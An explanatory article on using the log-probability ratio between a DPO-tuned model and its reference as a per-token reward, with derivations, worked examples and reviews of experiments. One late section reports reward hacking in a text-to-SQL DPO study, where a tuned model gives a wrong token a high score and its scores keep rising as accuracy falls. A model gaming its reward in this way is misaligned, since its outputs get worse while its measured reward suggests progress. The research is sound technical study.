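# Reading the log-probability ratio between a preference-tuned model and its reference model as a reward for each word

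## What is the log-probability ratio, and how is it computed for each word of a reply?

The log-probability ratio measures how much more or less probable a further round of training made a piece of text. It compares the language model after that training with the reference model, the version from which the training started. Researchers compute the ratio for whole replies and for the single words in them. Most of the interest concerns preference training, in which the model learns from judgements about which of two replies is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular method for such training, and its mathematics allows the ratio to be used as a reward. Readers can colour each word of a chatbot's answer by its ratio to see which words preference training made more or less probable.

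### From next-token prediction to preference tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. To write a reply, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws the marker that ends the reply. The probability of the whole reply is the probability of the first token given the prompt, times the probability of the second given the prompt and the first, and so on. Such products are tiny (below 10⁻³⁰ for a hundred tokens with a probability of one half each), so people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. All logarithms here and below are natural.

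Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this next-token training on a smaller collection of prompts with good replies, which produces the SFT model. Preference tuning then trains the model on comparisons between replies instead of examples to imitate. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) documented the whole sequence for a family of openly released models and added a last stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the same order of stages for the newer OLMo 3 models. In the experiments of *Olmo 3* (2025), reinforcement learning consistently gave better results when it started from the model already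 tuned with DPO than when it started from the SFT model.

Preference tuning trains a model on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two replies, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Human labellers did the marking in the original scheme, but today another language model often does it. Lambert and colleagues sampled four replies to each prompt from a pool of models and had GPT-4o rate every reply from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They used the reply with the highest mean rating as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the lower-rated replies. They trained their 8-billion-parameter model on about 271,000 such pairs. For 125,000 of OLMo 3's pairs, the developers had a large model, Qwen3-32B, write the preferred reply and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, write the rejected reply, with no judging of individual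 replies. "Human preference" is therefore a loose name for what these pairs record, and a token's score can reflect only what the labelling favoured.

### The DPO loss

Learning from pairs of replies requires a rule that connects preferences with numbers. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. In this model, each reply has a hidden reward, and the probability of preferring reply A to reply B is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the logistic function, where z is A's reward minus B's. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability. The probability is 50 percent when the rewards are equal, 73 percent when A's is higher by 1, and 88 percent when A's is higher by 2.

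The older way to apply this rule takes two steps. Developers first train an explicit reward model, a separate network that outputs one number for a reply, so that its numbers fit the recorded preferences. They then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards replies with a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can do without the separate network. They put a log-probability ratio where the Bradley-Terry model has the reward, and obtained a loss that trains the language model directly. For one pair the loss is

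$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)
$$

and training lowers its average over all pairs. Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred reply and y_l the rejected one, and Δ(y) is the log-probability ratio for a reply y, written as a difference of two logarithms. The symbol π_θ stands for the tuned model, the one in training, which the papers call the policy. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from which preference tuning started, usually the SFT model.

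For each reply, the loss uses the log-probability under the tuned model minus the log-probability under the reference model. The loss falls as this difference for the preferred reply grows relative to the difference for the rejected reply. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both differences are zero, the formula gives each reply an even chance of being the preferred one, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. The loss depends only on the gap between the two differences, so, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 6*, it can fall even while both replies lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses more.

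The larger the constant β (beta), the closer the method keeps the tuned model to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries of Reddit posts.

### Token score and reply score

The quantity that DPO puts in the place of the reward is β times the log ratio for a whole reply. Call it the reply score; the literature calls it DPO's implicit reward. Because the probability of a reply is a product over its tokens, the logarithm of the ratio splits into a sum with one term per token:

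$$
\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;=\; \sum_{t} \beta \left[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]
$$

Each term on the right is a token score, equal to β times the log of the ratio between the tuned model's probability for that token and the reference model's. Both probabilities are conditioned on the same preceding text, the prompt x and the earlier tokens y_{<t}. Under the derivation in *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), each token score is a reward for its own token. The token scores add up to the reply score simply because of the rules for logarithms, so this is not evidence that they divide it fairly among the words.

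A positive score means that the tuned model gives the token a higher probability there than the reference model does. A negative score means a lower probability, and zero means that training left it unchanged. The score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a rise from 1 to 2 percent counts as much as a rise from 40 to 80 percent. Because no probability can exceed one, a token with a probability of 90 percent under the reference model can score at most 0.105 before multiplication by β, while a token with 1 percent can score up to 4.6. Negative scores have no such limit.

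### The calculation, step by step

1. Take a finished reply together with its prompt. The author of the reply can be the tuned model, the reference model or a person; the arithmetic is the same.
2. Set prompt and reply in the chat format that the models expect, convert the text into tokens once, and run both models on the identical sequence. Neither model generates anything at this point.
3. At every position in the reply, look up the log-probability that each model gave to the token that actually stands there. The output at one position concerns the next token, and it is easy to be off by one. Leave out the tokens of the prompt, as DPO training code normally does; the experiments in *GAW-PO* (2026), which trained an OLMo 3 model with a variant of the method, mask them in the same way.
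4. Subtract the reference model's value from the tuned model's value and multiply by β.
5. Where a word consists of several tokens, add up their scores.
6. Colour the text, for instance with one colour for scores above zero, another for scores below, and stronger shades for larger values.

The fifth step is sound because the probabilities of a word's pieces multiply, so their logarithms add. But Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, noticed that many tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, mark where a word begins but not where it ends. The tokenizers of the GPT models, Pythia and Mistral work this way. Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces of "toxin" therefore gives a value that covers both "toxin" and longer words such as "toxins". The correct probability of the word is this product times the probability that a new word starts afterwards,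 divided by the probability that a new word starts where this one did.

When Pimentel and Meister applied the correction to two earlier linguistic studies, the measured quantities changed by statistically significant amounts, but the conclusions held. The correction affects a log ratio only where the two models assign different probabilities to a word being complete. Even then, it mostly shifts score between neighbouring words, because the factor applied at the end of one word is inverted and applied at the start of the next. The plain sum is usually good enough for a coloured picture, but a close comparison of two words should include the correction.

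### A worked example

Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to eat raw kidney beans, and the reply is "No, they contain toxins". The probabilities below and the division into tokens are invented. The example uses a β of 0.1.

| Token | Reference model | Tuned model | Ratio | Log ratio | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 0.693 | 0.069 |
| , | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
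| they | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.693 | −0.069 |
| contain | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.223 | 0.022 |
| tox | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.00 | 1.099 | 0.110 |
| ins | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.05 | 0.049 | 0.005 |
| Whole reply | 0.00768 | 0.03024 | 3.94 | 1.371 | 0.137 |

Adding up the token scores gives the 0.137 in the last row. Multiplying the probabilities in each column, dividing the products, and taking the logarithm gives the same result. The word "toxins" scores 0.110 + 0.005 = 0.115, the highest in the reply, followed by "No". Training lowered the probability of "they", perhaps because the tuned model in this example is more likely to name the beans again. The word still appears in the reply, which is unsurprising for a token with a probability of 0.25.

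The comma has a score of zero because its probability is equally high under both models. A token's score measures how much preference training changed its probability, so a word can be essential to a reply and still score zero. In a real calculation, the full stop and the marker that ends the reply would also have scores.

Suppose the rejected reply in the same pair is "Yes, they are fine", with an invented reply score of −0.400. The preferred reply's score is 0.537 higher, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 63 percent chance that this reply is the preferred one. The loss for the pair is 0.460, down from 0.693 at the start of training.

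### What one needs in practice

The calculation requires log-probabilities from both checkpoints (saved states of the model) for a text that one supplies. If a company gives access only to its finished model, the reference model's log-probabilities are unavailable. Both runs must use the same tokenizer, so that the positions line up, and the same chat template, the pattern of markers that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. If the templates differ, the difference between the log-probabilities reflects the templates as well as the training. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network in some training runs, must also be off. Lambert and colleagues disabled it in their reinforcement learning stage so that the two models' log-probabilities would not vary by chance.

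Tülu 3 includes a convenient pair of models to try this on. The model card for the Allen Institute for AI's *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO* lists Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT as the starting model for the DPO stage, and the chat template comes with the tokenizer. The two checkpoints behave quite differently. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of chat replies, the win rate rose from 12.4 percent after SFT to 33.5 percent after DPO. The score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 31.5 to 42.0, while the average over six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 87.2. The final Tülu 3 model is unsuitable because it also went through reinforcement learning, so its ratio to the SFT model would combine the effects of both stages.

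Lambert and colleagues trained with a length-normalised form of DPO, which divides each reply's log ratio by the number of tokens in the reply, and they set β to 5. The effective multiplier is therefore 5 divided by the length, which is 0.1 for a reply of 50 tokens and 0.01 for one of 500. Within one reply, this scales every score equally, so the pattern of colours stays the same. The multiplier differs between replies of different lengths, so anyone comparing them should say which multiplier they used or report the bare log ratio.

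As alternatives to Tülu 3, *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists SFT and DPO checkpoints for OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and the older Zephyr-7B-β, and reports that all of them were still downloadable without an access request in early October 2026. One can also train a preference-tuned model oneself, and then one knows exactly what the reference was. In the *GAW-PO* experiments, a full training run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, with β at 0.1 and about 209,000 preference pairs, took roughly 40 hours of GPU time.

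Once both checkpoints are on disk, colouring each word of a reply by its log-probability ratio takes little time. People do this because they believe they can use the scores to identify which words preference training promoted, a claim that goes well beyond the arithmetic.

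## Why may the ratio be read as a reward, and what kind of reward is it?

The case for reading the log ratio as a reward starts from an exact formula for the best tuned model, given the reward of every possible reply and the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov and colleagues solved this formula for the reward and obtained the log ratio plus a constant for each prompt. When Rafailov and colleagues repeated the step word by word in *From r to Q*, the added term changed from one word to the next. The log ratio for a word therefore measures how much that word improves the prospects of the whole reply, which can differ a good deal from any reward for the word itself.

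### From the reward to the best model

With r(x, y) as the reward for the reply y to a prompt x, reinforcement learning from preferences looks for the model π that maximises

$$
\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\,r(x,y) - \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)\Big]
$$

The expression in brackets is the reward for a reply minus a penalty for differing from the reference model, and the formula averages this difference over replies sampled from π. The average of the log ratio alone is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so researchers call this approach KL-regularised reinforcement learning.

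At the best model, the expression in brackets has the same value for every reply. If one reply had a higher reward after the penalty than another, the model would gain by shifting probability towards it, and the penalty for that reply would grow until the difference was gone. Call the common value V(x). Setting the brackets equal to V(x) and solving for the model gives

$$
\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad V(x) = \beta \log Z(x)
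$$

The best model π* gives each reply its probability under the reference model, multiplied by e^(r/β) and divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. With β at 1, a reply with a reward of 2 becomes 7.4 times more probable relative to a reply with a reward of 0. With β at 0.1 the factor is about 485 million, so when β is small, the reward can outweigh almost any difference between the reference model's probabilities. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) presents the same formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence that updates it.

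Taking logarithms and moving the terms around turns the formula into an expression for the reward:

$$
r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big(\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)
$$

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum runs over every text the model could write. DPO doesn't need it, because β log Z(x) is the same for two replies to one prompt and cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the probability this formula gives that the preferred reply wins.

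A reply's score equals its reward minus V(x), which depends on the prompt, so we can use scores to rank replies to the same prompt but not replies to different prompts. If a reply to one prompt scores 0.5 and a reply to another scores 0.2, that gives no reason to think the first reply is better. Rafailov and colleagues treat rewards as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt, since such rewards lead to the same preferences and the same best model. In each family of equivalent rewards, only the one for which Z(x) is 1 exactly equals β times a log ratio.

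### The same step for a single token

*From r to Q* treats the text so far as the state s, the next token as the action a, and the text with that token appended as the next state s′. Each token can receive a reward r(s, a). In ordinary reinforcement learning from preferences, this reward is zero for every token except the one that ends the reply, which receives the explicit reward model's score for the whole reply. The derivation allows the reward to be distributed across the tokens in any way.

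Let V(s), the value, be the most that a model can still expect to collect from s onward, counting later rewards and subtracting later penalties. Once the reply has ended, V is zero. At the last choice before the end, the problem has the same shape as the whole-reply problem, with single tokens in place of replies. One choice earlier, a token brings its own reward now and the value V(s′) of the text it leads to, so r(s, a) + V(s′) takes the place of the reward. Working backwards through the text in this way, one finds for every token

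$$
\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)
$$

The left side is the token score, and the right side is the token's own reward plus the change in value that the token causes. In reinforcement learning, r(s, a) + V(s′) is called the token's Q-value, and the Q-value minus V(s) is its advantage. The token score is therefore an advantage. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also starts from this identity.

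The literature does not always distinguish the log ratio from the Q-value. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, equates the two, yet its formula adds β log Z(s) to the ratio to get Q. That term is V(s), so the ratio alone is Q minus V. The subtitle of *From r to Q* ("Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function") can be misread in the same way. It refers to the model's outputs before normalisation, and the Q-value in that paper also includes a term for the reference model.

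In the sum of a finished reply's token scores, the intermediate values cancel because each V is added once and subtracted once. The total is the sum of the rewards minus V at the prompt, which agrees with the whole-reply formula. For an unfinished reply, the total also includes the last V. Ranking partial replies by their probability under the tuned model is therefore the same as ranking them by their reward so far, minus the penalty, plus the value of what they lead to.

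Rafailov and colleagues tested this consequence on Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step instead of one. Across 256 test prompts, GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one people had preferred 10 to 15 percent more often with five beams than with one. More than five beams made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, a decline the researchers connect with over-optimisation of an imperfect reward. The gain at five beams fits the theory, but a more thorough search for probable text could also improve summaries for other reasons.

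### An example with two words

Suppose a reply can begin with "I'm" or "The", and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. In this example, "The" ends the reply, while "I'm" is followed by "sorry" or "sure", again with a probability of 0.5 each. Only "I'm sorry" receives a reward, of 2, on the word "sorry". β is 1, and the calculation starts from the end of the reply.

After "I'm", the reference model has a 50% chance of reaching a reward of 2 and a 50% chance of reaching a reward of 0, so V = log(0.5 × e² + 0.5 × e⁰) = 1.43. At the prompt, it is equally likely to choose "I'm", which has a value of 1.43, or "The", which has a value of 0, so V = log(0.5 × e^1.43 + 0.5 × e⁰) = 0.95. Each token's score is the value after it minus the value before it.

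| Text so far | Token | Reward | V before | V after | Token score | Reference model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (prompt) | I'm | 0 | 0.95 | 1.43 | +0.48 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| (prompt) | The | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.95 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| I'm | sorry | 2 | 1.43 | 0 | +0.57 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| I'm | sure | 0 | 1.43 | 0 | −1.43 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

"I'm" has no reward of its own, but it scores nearly as high as "sorry" because it can lead to the rewarded reply. In "I'm sure", which has no reward, "I'm" keeps its positive score, but the negative score of "sure" more than cancels it. The reply sums to −0.95, the same as "The", which also has no reward. "Sure" scores lower than "The" because it rules out the rewarded reply after "I'm" had made that reply more likely.

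The split between the two good words depends on the reference model's probabilities. If the reference model had been certain to write "sorry" after "I'm", the value after "I'm" would already be 2. "Sorry" would then score 2 − 2 = 0, and "I'm" would score +0.57. If the reference model had given "sorry" a probability of only 0.1, "I'm" would score +0.22 and "sorry" +1.51. The reward is 2 on the same word in every case, but colouring the text by score would highlight "I'm" in the first of these cases and mainly "sorry" in the second.

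The example also shows how these advantages differ from ordinary ones, which average zero over the choices of the model they describe. At the first word, the scores average −0.24 when the reference model chooses the word and +0.20 when the tuned model does. At any point in any text, the average score is zero or negative for tokens from the reference model and zero or positive for tokens from the tuned model. The scores in a reply written by the tuned model will therefore tend to add up to a positive total, whatever the reply's subject or quality.

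### Rewards that no data can tell apart

The derivation shows that we can't recover the real reward for each word from the scores, so we can't tell whether it fell on "sorry" or on "I'm". Suppose the reward scheme instead gave 2 for "I'm", 0 for "sorry", and −2 for "sure" if it followed "I'm". Every complete reply would get the same total reward as before, so the best model and all four scores in the table would stay the same.

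The second scheme is an example of potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. This method assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. *PGPO* (2026) stresses that the bonus must come from the potentials of the two states and cannot be an arbitrary bonus for an action. Along a path, the bonuses add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, because the potentials in between cancel. If all finished replies have the same potential, shaping changes the total reward for every reply to a prompt by the same amount, so preferences between the replies don't change. In the example, the potential is 2 after "I'm" and zero everywhere else.

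For text, preferences between whole replies carry information about each reply's total reward but none about how that total is divided among tokens. A state contains all the tokens that led to it, so there is only one path to each state. If two ways of dividing rewards give every finished reply the same total, the difference between them, added up to a given point, depends only on the text so far and is therefore a potential. Any two divisions with the same totals are thus shaped versions of each other.

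Even complete knowledge of the tuned model wouldn't identify a unique reward for each token. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves a theorem about agents whose objective includes a bonus for randomness, a family that includes KL-regularised models. Their behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping, rewards on steps that never occur, and a redistribution of reward among the possible next states. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) confirms that two rewards lead to the same such policy if and only if they differ by shaping and redistribution. Within a reply, each token leads to exactly one next state, so redistribution changes nothing, but the ambiguity from shaping remains.

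Theorem 1 of *From r to Q* shows that every family of equivalent token rewards that fits the Bradley-Terry model contains a member equal to β times a log ratio, so DPO can in principle learn the best model for any token-level reward. A normalisation singles out that member by requiring the average of e^(score/β) over the reference model's choices to equal one at each point in the text, which is the same as requiring the tuned model's probabilities to add up to one. This normalisation is a sensible convention, and anyone with the two models can compute the resulting reward, but researchers also use other conventions.

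*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) splits a reply's reward among its tokens. It runs an explicit reward model on ever longer beginnings of the reply and gives each token the change in the model's output when that token is added. In the paper's illustration, a reply to the question whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse has a total reward of 0.8, and the word "Yes" gets the largest share. The shares add up to the reward for the reply minus the reward model's output for the prompt alone. Li and colleagues defend the method with the same shaping argument, and splitting the reward this way doesn't change which model is best. If the reward model in the example above gave 0 for the prompt, 1 for "I'm" and 2 for "I'm sorry", each of the two words would get 1. The log ratio gives them +0.48 and +0.57. Neither split is wrong, and the preferences give no basis for choosing between them.

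So the statement "training rewarded the word *sorry*" has no definite meaning under this theory. But we can say that choosing "sorry" improved the expected outcome compared with the reference model's alternatives at that point. This is still useful, because a developer trying to find where a reply went wrong may care more about the word that committed the model to a bad reply than about the word a labeller would have objected to.

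### What the derivation assumes

The token score is the advantage for the reward behind the recorded preferences only if four conditions hold:

1. Training has reached the optimum, so that the tuned model is the exact solution of the KL-regularised problem.
2. Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the sum of a reply's token rewards as its hidden reward.
3. The two replies in each pair start from the same text and continue to the end marker.
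4. The chosen token alone determines the next state.

The fourth condition holds inside a reply because the next state is always the old text plus one more token. It fails when a user writes something between two assistant turns. The third condition holds for ordinary preference pairs unless a length limit cuts a reply off. A reply that is cut off doesn't end in a state with a value of zero, so the value of its last state enters the comparison.

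The Bradley-Terry condition is doubtful for much of the data now in use. It assumes that either reply in a pair has some chance of being preferred, but in the OLMo 3 pairs that contain one reply from a large model and one from a very small model, the large model's reply is always labelled as preferred. Under Bradley-Terry, a reply is certain to be preferred only if the difference in reward is infinite, so the loss on these pairs keeps falling as long as training widens the difference. The final scores therefore depend partly on when the developers stop training.

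Reaching the optimum is the most demanding of the four because a real network may be unable to represent it, however much data it is trained on. The derivation lets the tuned model take any probability distribution over replies. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and reply, so changing the probability of one reply changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest approximation to the true reward that the network can express, and that which approximation counts as closest depends on how often each pair of replies occurs in the data.

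Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three replies whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference model assigns all three the same probability, and the trained model has one adjustable parameter, which can raise the probability of the first reply only by lowering that of the second. If nearly all comparisons in the data are between the first and third replies, DPO correctly learns that the first is better and raises its probability. The second reply, which is the best of the three, therefore loses probability and ends with the lowest score, and the model's average reward falls below that of the reference model. Gopalan and colleagues prove that this happens even with unlimited data that fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

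The example has one parameter, whereas a language model has billions, and the analysis relies on a large β, which keeps the tuned model near the reference. The example therefore proves that such reversals can occur but doesn't show how common they are. It also shows that a text's low score can be a by-product of comparisons between other replies.

There is also direct evidence that token scores settle slowly. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked their magnitudes through a DPO run and found that the ranking of tokens moved closer to the final ranking as training went on. But the fifth of tokens with the largest scores at earlier checkpoints had only limited overlap with the top fifth at the end, and these are the tokens a reader notices, because they are the most strongly coloured.

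### A second argument for the log ratio

The argument so far starts from the KL penalty, so a sceptic could object that the log ratio appears in the result because the penalty already contains it. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) derives the same form from assumptions about how the data were generated. It supposes that preferred replies come from the reference model and rejected replies from a worse model. It also assumes that the ratio of the reference model to the worse model is proportional to the ratio of the target model to the reference model, raised to a power β. In other words, the change from the reference model to the target continues in the same direction as the change from the worse model to the reference. Under this condition, β times the log ratio, plus any constant, is the only reward for which maximising the likelihood of the preferences recovers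 the target model.

The condition also determines which distribution the rejected replies should come from. In the "I'm sorry" example, with the tuned model as the target, the ideal source of rejected replies would write "The" 64 percent of the time, "I'm sure" 32 percent and "I'm sorry" 4 percent. Won and colleagues built an artificial dataset this way, and DPO came closer to the target than four rival objectives. On two real datasets, UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model once with the log ratio as the reward and once with the tuned model's log-probability alone. A separate reward model scored the log-ratio version's replies higher. This result supports keeping the reference model in the formula, but it doesn't show whether real preference data meet the condition. The theorems also assume a dataset that covers every possible text, and they concern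 whole replies, so they offer no further support for dividing the reward among tokens.

### Models tuned by other methods

Many models we might want to examine were never trained with DPO. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* that the log ratio can be read as a reward for any fine-tuned model. If the reward in the KL-regularised problem is β times the log ratio between the fine-tuned model and its starting point, the best model for that reward is the fine-tuned model itself. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) uses this argument to justify experiments on models trained with SFT as well as DPO.

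The argument is correct but very weak. It holds for any two language models that can produce the same texts. If a faulty training run damaged the tuned model, the implicit reward would be higher for text that the damage made more likely. The argument guarantees that some reward fits the change in the model, but not that this reward is related to what people preferred. It also does not give a value for β, and Mitchell and colleagues use the log ratio without one.

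They did show that the ratio can carry a general change in behaviour from one model to another. They took the log ratio between a small fine-tuned model and its pretrained version and added it, token by token, to the log-probabilities of a large pretrained model. Averaged over three model families, and with GPT-4 as the judge, the combined model achieved nearly 70 percent of the gain in factual accuracy that a large fine-tuned model has over a small one. The fine-tuned models in one family came from SFT on conversations with ChatGPT, and those in another from SFT and reinforcement learning, so the ratio can carry the change whichever method produced it.

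The case for reading the ratio as a reward is stronger when the model was trained by reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model and a KL penalty, because that training pursues the objective from which the formula was derived. *Aligning language models with human preferences* shows that maximising this objective is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the model and π*. If training brings the model close to π*, β times the log ratio is close to the reward model's score minus a constant for each prompt, provided that the reference model and β are the ones used in the penalty during that training run. The scores then reflect the reward model's ratings, including the mistaken ones.

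The tuning method doesn't need an explicit KL penalty. According to *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024), any method that achieves a comparable trade-off between reward and KL divergence must end up close to the KL-regularised optimum. Under simplifying assumptions about the language model and the reward, this includes best-of-N sampling, which generates N replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. "Close" means that the KL divergence is small, and KL divergence is an average over the replies a model typically writes. Individual log ratios can still be far off, especially for improbable words, whose errors hardly affect the average. The result doesn't cover a model that moved far from its reference model for a modest gain in reward, so only the weak argument of Mitchell and colleagues applies to such a model.

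## Do the scores pick out the words that made a reply better or worse?

The token score is an advantage only if training has reached the optimum, so only experiments can show whether a real model's scores mark the right words. Researchers have coloured example texts by score, and in some examples the scores seem to mark the right words, while in others they clearly fail to. Researchers have also used the scores to train other models. These experiments show that the scores contain useful information, but a model can improve even when many of the scores mark the wrong words.

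By definition, a high score means that preference training made a word more probable. Training can also make bad words more probable, so a word can correctly get a high score even if it made the reply worse.

### Planted errors in Reddit summaries

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues planted errors in correct summaries to see how the scores changed. They used the Pythia model from their beam-search test, tuned with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, with the SFT model as the reference. In the main example, the writer of a post gave a salary range of $38,000 to $45,000 in an interview, was offered $38,000 for an entry-level job, and wonders whether to negotiate. The correct summary mentions an offer of "38k" and a "great entry level position", which the altered copy changes to "250k" and "great management position". Rafailov and colleagues coloured every token in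 both versions according to its score.

By their account, the colours mark both false statements, while the other tokens keep similar values even though every score after "250k" depends on text that contains the error. A job that pays 250,000 dollars could well be a management position, yet the scores marked those words too. For two more pairs in the appendix, the researchers planted "busted knee" in the summary of a post by a runner with shin splints and "iPhone" in the summary of a post about video cameras. They describe the evidence as qualitative and call for a large-scale study.

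Whether the errors scored high or low is less clear. The caption says that darker tokens have higher scores and that the model "correctly highlights the erroneous statements". If the highlighted tokens are the dark ones, the errors received high scores, when a reward should give them low ones. But Rafailov and colleagues also write in the appendix that the model correctly classifies each pair, which presumably means that the altered summary has the lower reply score. If the unaltered words kept similar scores, the altered words must have lowered the total. The written description therefore suggests that the false words, taken together, scored lower than the words they replaced, but it doesn't establish that they scored below zero or lower than every other word in the summary.

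Even a score below zero would be weak evidence of an error. On the same dataset, the average reply score of the preferred summaries fell during DPO when SFT came first, so many words in good summaries must also have negative scores. Comparing a word with an alternative in the same place, as these pairs allow, is more informative than looking only at its colour.

The three pairs also don't show whether the scores pick out false words or merely surprising ones. Suppose the reference model gives "250" a probability of 0.001 at that point in the summary and the tuned model gives it 0.0005. The log ratio is −0.69. If DPO has only taught the model to stick closer to the wording of the post, an accurate but unusual phrase, such as "the bottom of that range", could also lose half its probability and get the same score. A fuller experiment would include accurate but unexpected replacements alongside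 the false ones and count how often the scores single out the accurate ones.

### Errors that the tuned model writes itself

The researchers wrote the false words in the Reddit pairs. The scores are less likely to expose a mistake that the tuned model makes itself. The model wrote the wrong word because it gave that word a fair probability, and preference training may have raised that probability.

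Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe such a case in text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query. They fine-tuned ten models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on Bird, a benchmark for this task. They then sampled queries from each model, ran them to separate correct from incorrect ones, and applied DPO to the resulting pairs. When the training data contained only the final queries, DPO lowered the accuracy of six of the ten models.

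The researchers coloured the tokens of a query that a DPO model had written and the database couldn't run. One wrong token has an exceptionally high score. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that a model gets a high reward without doing the task well. The token doesn't occur in the training data, so no preference pair can have rewarded it directly. Its probability must have risen as a by-product of training on other text, much as the best reply lost probability in the three-reply example of Gopalan and colleagues.

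The averages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model the researchers analysed most closely, follow the same pattern. After each pass through the training data, they sampled new queries from the model and averaged the reply scores. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the average score kept rising. The database couldn't run 2.0 percent of the queries after SFT and 19.6 percent after DPO, and the average query grew from 173 to 219 characters.

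The reply score, averaged over a model's own samples, is β times the model's KL divergence from the reference model, so it rises as the model moves away from the reference, whether the model is getting better or worse. This is a simpler explanation for the rise than Liu and colleagues' view that the average score is the model's assessment of its own performance. In a second set of runs, they added step-by-step reasoning written by GPT-4o-mini to the training data. DPO then raised accuracy from 57.4 to 61.9 percent, and the average score rose and levelled off along with accuracy, so distance from the reference model happened to track quality in those runs.

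This coloured query shows that a reader who uses the scores to proofread a tuned model's own output may miss the errors that preference training introduced. One example can't show how often a bad token gets a high score.

### Line breaks, missed amounts and outliers

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, make two general objections to using the log ratio as a reward for single tokens. They argue that it ties a token's reward to the probability the model gives that token, and that a badly trained model can give a high probability to a wrong token. They also argue that dividing by the reference model's probability adds uncertainty and produces outliers.

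The objection about confidence is too broad, because a token that was just as probable before training scores zero, however confident the tuned model is. The objection applies when training raised the probability of a wrong token, as in the SQL query.

The objection about outliers is sound. The score depends on a ratio, and when a token has a very low probability under the reference model, a small absolute error in either probability changes that ratio a great deal. The strongest colours in a text can therefore fall on such tokens.

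Chen and colleagues illustrate both problems with answers to a question from GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren. The DPO scores are high for line breaks in both the preferred and the rejected answer, while important amounts such as "$7", "$133" and "$135" hardly stand out. The researchers' reward model, Q-RM, gives the correct "0.05" a high reward and the incorrect "$135" a low one.

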